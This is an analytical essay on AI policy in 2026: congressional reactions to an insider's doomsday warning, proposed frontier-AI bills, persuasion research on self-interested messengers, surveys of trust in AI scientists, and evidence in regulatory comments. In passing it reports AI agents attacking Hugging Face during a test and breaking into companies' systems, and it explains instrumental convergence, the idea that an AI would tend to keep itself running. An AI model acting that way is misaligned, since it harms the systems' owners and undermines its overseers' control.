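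Within three days of Coxon's post, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and others proposed a special committee. House Republican leaders showed no sign of urgency, and the House had only four more days of business before the election. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that extreme predictions usually damaged the credibility of those who made them.

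*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that a bipartisan group of senators might introduce a bill the following week. By 29 September, the group's talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). President Trump instead signed an accord that month with the heads of the large AI companies. It relies mainly on voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

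Not all the bills in Congress were a response to Coxon. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran had already introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system, and fine it up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. It was still in committee in late November. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers systems offered to customers and incidents outside structured testing. The attack that prompted it began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released, so the act might not have applied. People who run such tests could have warned the drafters about this, which would have helped Congress more than another estimate of the chance of extinction.

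The November elections improved the prospects for a law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that Democrats won both houses of Congress, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Whether to create a special committee was still undecided at the start of December, because some incoming chairs did not want to lose control of the subject.

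By then Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI to consider. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, the draft SAFE AI Act and the revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, with power to block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which is close to what Altman requested in 2023. None had become law, and AP expected a hard fight, partly because Trump objects to anything that might hold the industry back.

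## Whom the public believes and whose evidence regulators use

The huge audience for Coxon's post doesn't show how many readers believed him. Forlini thought his warning had value partly because he had given up his shares. Since the 1960s, psychologists have tested whether people in general give more weight to speakers who seem to argue against their own interests. More recently, researchers have measured how much Americans trust the people who build AI, and what kinds of evidence companies and others send to American regulators.

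### Speakers who argue against their own side

In 1966 the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had a criminal argue for or against stronger law enforcement. Most people would expect a criminal to want weaker enforcement. According to Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human*, a book chapter on persuasion, the criminal was very persuasive when arguing for stronger enforcement. The chapter also describes an experiment in which people changed their opinions more when a contrary opinion seemed to come from the poet T. S. Eliot than from a fellow student. Hinton had both advantages when he left Google, since he was famous in his field and seemed to be speaking against his own interests.

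Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken ran a more detailed experiment, published in 1978, which Wood summarises in her thesis. Participants read about a small town whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could change its waste disposal drastically and risk financial trouble, or change it gradually and risk ruining the river permanently. The researchers described the dispute so that participants would start neutral.

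Participants then read a pro-environment speech by a lawyer running for mayor. The researchers varied whether he had past ties to industry or to environmental groups, and whether he was speaking to the company's workers or to environmentalists and businesspeople who depended on tourism.

The speech was more persuasive when it did not fit the lawyer's background or his audience. Participants thought he was sincere but biased when he had an environmental background, and insincere when he was speaking to environmentalists. In 2025, Altman was in a similar position to the lawyer speaking to environmentalists when he told senators who disliked regulation that government approval of AI models would be disastrous.

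In her thesis, Wood tested whether the effect would hold if listeners disagreed with the speaker from the start. The main analysis covered 288 female psychology students, who read two interviews with a student called Jim H. In the first, he supported or opposed unlimited free speech. In the second, he gave his view on restricting pornography on campus, which always differed from the participant's, either moderately or strongly. A control group learned nothing about his views on free speech.

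Participants thought Jim was less biased and more influenced by factual evidence when he broke with his earlier views, for example when he defended free speech but wanted restrictions on pornography. But the effect on their own opinions was weak, and the thesis is inconsistent about its direction. According to the results section, Jim changed more minds when his position was predictable, but the discussion section states the opposite. The discussion is probably right, because it fits the other ratings, but the experiment only weakly supports the theory.

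The advantage of surprise persisted even when Jim's position was extreme, contrary to what Wood had expected. Extreme messages changed opinions about as much as moderate ones, although participants thought Jim more objective when he was moderate. This is mildly encouraging for people who warn that AI may cause human extinction, although their warning is much more extreme than a firm opinion about pornography on campus.

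Wood also found that participants remembered fewer of Jim's arguments when he surprised them than when they knew nothing about his background. They may have taken the surprise as a reason to believe him and paid less attention to what he said. If people respond to AI researchers in the same way, a dramatic resignation could persuade them of a weak argument as easily as a strong one.

These experiments may not carry over well to AI. Wood's participants considered the pornography issue neither important nor unimportant, and she expected people to rely on clues about the speaker mainly when a topic did not involve them much. Someone who fears losing their job to AI may study the arguments more closely. Predictable speakers also do not always lose much influence. Wood cites a 1968 experiment by Koeske and Crano in which listeners found such a speaker slightly less credible than one they knew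 nothing about, but were persuaded just as much.

### Trust in AI scientists and companies

Surveys can show what people suspect about a speaker before they hear the message. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compared Americans' opinions of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. It used a national panel run for the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, with more than 1,500 adults in each round. Respondents rated each group from 1 to 5 on 13 points, with higher scores being more favourable.

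| | AI scientists, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 | Scientists in general, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.83 | 3.91 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.62 | 3.56 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.31 | 3.19 |
| Unbiased in their own area | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.24 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.99 | 2.85 |
| Benefit the country | 3.37 | 3.50 | 3.87 |

AI scientists scored close to the others on competence but far below them on trustworthiness. Americans seem to doubt AI scientists' motives and values more than their knowledge, which is closer to suspecting reporting bias than ignorance. AI scientists' lowest score was for unintended consequences, so a respondent could distrust them because their work seems dangerous, without thinking that they lie about it. Such a respondent might readily believe an AI scientist who confirms the danger.

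Liberals and conservatives differed much less in their opinions of AI scientists than in their opinions of climate scientists. On the same five-point scale, the gap was 1.32 for climate science in 2023 but 0.28 for AI in 2025, down from 0.48 a year earlier. AI scientists therefore still had a chance to reach people in both parties, which climate scientists had largely lost. The figures predate the attacks by AI agents and the fights over AI in the 2026 elections, so the gap may have grown since then.

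Walter and colleagues asked about AI scientists as a single group. A respondent might have pictured a university professor, a researcher at OpenAI or even a chief executive, so the scores can't show whether a tie to a company caused the distrust. They also don't show what a person would think of a particular scientist who had resigned.

In a nationally representative American survey from 2023, respondents who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions on AI (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*). Those who trusted the government more, or saw greater risks, were more inclined to support both mild measures, such as slowing development, and strong ones, such as bans.

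This pattern makes it hard to predict how the public would respond to a company that asks for regulation, as Anthropic does. The people most likely to believe the company are the least inclined to want restrictions, and those who do want them are more likely to distrust its reasons. A survey taken at one time can't show which attitude came first, and some people may say they trust AI companies because they already dislike regulation.

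### Changing the messenger

Experiments can separate the effect of the speaker from that of the message by showing different people the same text attributed to different sources. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, did this with a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. Some read that AI would help the environment by saving energy, and others that it would harm the environment by using so much. The researchers attributed each text to either an academic scientist or a news outlet. A control group read nothing.

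Participants then rated AI's likely effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The control group averaged about 9. The positive text raised the rating by about 20 points when it came from the scientist and 21 when it came from the news outlet, while the negative text lowered it by about 28 and 30 points, respectively. The messenger clearly affected only one of the many other outcomes, how much people wanted a refrigerator with AI, and with so many comparisons, that difference could easily be due to chance.

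The result is a reason not to assume that the speaker matters more than what they say. But it is weak evidence about insiders, because neither messenger had an obvious stake in AI. The journalist was also reporting scientists' findings, so both versions drew on the authority of science. The difference might have been larger if the same texts had come from an AI company and a campaigner against data centres.

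Brodeur and colleagues also found that people's beliefs changed more than their views on policy. The negative text lowered ratings of AI's environmental effect by about 29 points overall but raised support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies by only about 5, on a scale of the same length. It also made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general, while the positive text had no clear effect on this broader view. If this holds for other subjects, an alarming message about one danger can damage AI's reputation more widely without creating much support for a particular law.

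An experiment in China came closer to testing insiders. For *Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, Zhang (April 2026) showed 635 adults an invented social media post about a visible or invisible AI risk. The post was attributed to one of six sources: an AI, scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media or popular science commentators. Participants had to look at it for 40 seconds. They rated the post's credibility and their fear of AI, and reported their trust in AI and in science before and after reading it.

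The experiment's design and raw data are public, but there is not yet a public analysis of which source people believed. About 106 people saw each source, enough to detect a moderate difference between two sources but not a small one. The experiment compares AI companies with scientists, but a company's official account is a different kind of source from an employee who has just resigned. Results from China may not apply in America or Britain, where people have different reasons to trust or distrust governments and companies.

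Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, randomly assigned 111 AI experts one of four short readings and asked for their opinions before and after. Three of the readings warned about technology and were written by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; Bill Joy, who co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems; and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI. The fourth was a news article that did not discuss extinction. The texts differed as well as the writers' backgrounds, so if one reading changed more minds, the cause could have been its argument, its style or its author.

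None of these experiments tests whether the same warning persuades people more when it comes from a former insider than from an outsider. Researchers could test this by showing all participants an identical warning and changing only whether the speaker is described as a current lab employee, a former employee who lost shares by leaving, a professor with no tie to industry, or a campaigner. Participants would say how likely they thought the danger was before and after reading, and whether they thought the speaker knew the truth and was willing to tell it.

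The older research gives some reason to expect the employee who lost shares to do best, but the difference could be small, as it was between the scientist and the news outlet. A good test would also include reassuring messages. A safety researcher whose funding depends on public concern would be speaking against their own interest by saying the danger is small, and ought to gain credibility for the same reason as an executive who says it is large.

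### What people who build AI believe

People who trust insiders for their experience should also know how much insiders agree with each other. Before their reading, experts in Field's survey rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives their average ratings by type of work.

| | AI safety researchers | Other academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
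| We can always turn AI systems off if they behave badly | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.9 |

Academics and people in industry gave similar answers, and the small differences between them could be due to chance. Safety researchers disagreed sharply with both. In this sample, an expert's specialism predicted their view of the danger much better than whether they worked for a company. Ties to companies also did not predict the opinions of Hinton, Bengio and LeCun in their disagreement.

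The sample is too small to settle the question. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted took part, and at most 18 of them worked in industry and 10 in safety. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, to which Field also belonged. The categories also overlap. Hubinger, for example, is both a safety researcher and an employee of a frontier lab.

Field also asked how well the experts knew some of the ideas behind the warnings, including "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as keeping themselves running. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The least concerned experts knew these ideas least well, and Field concluded that safety researchers should explain them better. This might help, but people who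 already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers, and being familiar with a theory doesn't show that it is right.

A much larger survey found less alarm. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited almost 100,000 people who had published AI papers to take part in summer 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. About 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations. The paper compares their answers with 2023 surveys of the British public.

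AI researchers were far more optimistic than the British public about AI's benefits. Among researchers, 87% thought the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks, compared with 57% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could not improve people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. But both groups picked disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime from a list as the three leading harms.

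The team also asked the researchers what single thing worried them most about AI. Only 3% named a risk to humanity's existence. About 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse, 9% misinformation and 7% jobs. Another 4% were most worried about keeping AI under control or in line with human values. Politicians who heard only from Hinton, Amodei and Coxon would have a poor idea of most AI researchers' main concerns in 2024.

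O'Donovan and colleagues use these answers to criticise surveys that ask AI researchers for the probability of human extinction, such as AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. They argue that such surveys treat researchers as though they had privileged knowledge of the future. A single percentage also hides how uncertain and divided researchers are, and the question gives them no chance to raise other concerns.

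That criticism is reasonable, but their own question can't show that researchers think extinction is unlikely. Someone who puts a 5% chance on extinction may still worry more about fraud, which is already happening, and so give the same answer as someone who thinks extinction is impossible. The researchers also answered two years before AI agents began breaking into companies' systems, and some would probably answer differently now.

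Forecasts are also hard to avoid altogether. O'Donovan and colleagues speak well of a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence because it asked scientists to reflect on their own field. But its best-known result, that 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, is also a forecast. If builders' forecasts of disaster deserve little weight, so do their forecasts that progress will stall.

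Researchers may be more ambivalent than either the public or the best-known insiders. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey by Bao and others in which 41% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. They also summarise the Pew Research Center's 2025 comparison of the public with 1,013 AI experts. The experts were more optimistic about the technology, but both groups wanted more regulation.

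### The evidence in public comments

Regulators hear from insiders in writing as well as at hearings. When an American federal agency proposes a rule, it generally has to invite public comments and consider them before deciding. Most agencies publish the comments they receive. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used these comments in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* to study who gives agencies evidence about AI and what kind of evidence they give.

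The study covered 40 proposed rules or requests for information from 10 agencies. All clearly concerned AI and had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance. Together they attracted 13,698 comments. The researchers removed comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, along with supplementary attachments and near-identical letters from organised campaigns. The remaining 2,664 comments came from people and organisations that had time to write at length, so they don't represent the public as a whole.

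Businesses sent 709 of these comments, or about 27%, more than any other group. This excludes comments from their trade associations, which the team counted separately.

The team used a language model to find the sources that each comment cited. They checked the output against documents they had marked by hand, and about a fifth of the citations the model identified were wrong. They then sorted the sources into research articles, government documents, legal sources and websites, and compared comments of equal length. In the table, 2 means twice as many citations as in a business comment of the same length.

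| | All sources | Research articles | Government documents | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 | No clear difference |
| Trade associations | 1.7 | No clear difference | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Businesses cited less than every other group except individuals, and they mostly cited websites. Their trade associations cited much more law and government material. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies write from experience and leave the legal case to their associations. If so, an official who read only the companies' comments would miss much of the industry's argument.

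A little over half of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 of them accounted for 55% of these citations. They were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. Self-citation is often reasonable, since the organisation that ran an experiment knows it best. But an agency that receives the same group's papers in response to many questions may mistake one group's view for a wide body of evidence.

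About 64% of businesses' citations to their own research were to preprints, papers that had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38% for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations. Preprints are also normal in AI research and made up 42% of all the research that commenters cited, so the difference may partly reflect how companies publish.

Tran and colleagues expected that companies might overwhelm agencies with technical material in their comments, one form of what von Knebel calls information capture. They found little support for this, since companies cited less than most other commenters. They think this result is hard to reconcile with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy and, like Casper and colleagues, suspect that those calls are a delaying tactic.

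Counting citations can't show whether companies share only the information that suits them. A lab that has tested its model for dangerous abilities may know more about them than anyone has published, yet cite nothing. University researchers cite many papers partly because they can't see companies' internal evidence. Businesses may have cited little in their comments because they had little evidence or because they kept what they had to themselves.

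The study also puts all businesses in one category, so a bank or film studio that comments on an AI rule is grouped with OpenAI, even though they may want opposite things. The averages therefore can't show how frontier labs behave, or whether Anthropic gives regulators better evidence than Meta.

Tran and colleagues are too generous when they call civil society groups "honest brokers" for citing many kinds of source. The political scientist Roger Pielke uses that term for those who widen the choices open to a decision-maker, and contrasts them with "issue advocates", who argue for one policy. A campaigner can cite research, law and news articles that all support the same conclusion. The team did not analyse what commenters used their citations to argue, so it could not tell a broad review from a well-documented one-sided case.

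### From evidence to influence

An agency can cite a comment without following its advice. Tran and colleagues could not measure whether the evidence changed any AI rule, partly because many of the proposals had not yet led to regulation. But they describe research on other subjects that suggests citations are a poor measure of influence. In Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, about two-thirds of agencies' citations of public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love thinks agencies do this to protect their decisions in court.

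Commenters with more resources may still have an advantage. Early studies found little sign that business had disproportionate influence over federal rules, but later studies by Susan Webb Yackee and others, which used more data, found that it did. In a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. An AI company could supply both without citing any published research, so its comments may be more useful to officials than the counts suggest.

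There is much less evidence about hearings and news coverage. Tran and colleagues write that the AI industry has an "enormous advantage" over other groups in the media, lobbying and congressional testimony, but they give no count of witnesses or of people quoted. O'Donovan and colleagues say that a few powerful voices dominate public debate, which is plausible, but they didn't measure it. Birhane and colleagues studied 100 articles, but they counted patterns of corporate influence rather than whom the journalists quoted.

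Altman's two Senate hearings fit the claim. Two of the three witnesses in 2023 were company executives, as were all four in 2025. But these hearings were unusually prominent, so they can't represent all the others. A proper count would cover every hearing on AI over several years and record each witness's current and past employers, investments and funding. Without those details, Marcus would count only as a professor, although he had founded AI companies, and Coxon as an independent witness, although he still owned shares in OpenAI.

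Even a complete count would not show whom legislators believed. Politicians may choose witnesses who already agree with them, as Menin's invitation to Coxon suggests. Those in different parties may also read different research. Tran and colleagues cite a study of congressional committees and think tanks aligned with different parties, in which only 5% of the scientific papers these groups cited were cited by both sides. If AI becomes as partisan as climate change, an insider's credibility may depend more on which party called them to testify than on what they learned in the lab.
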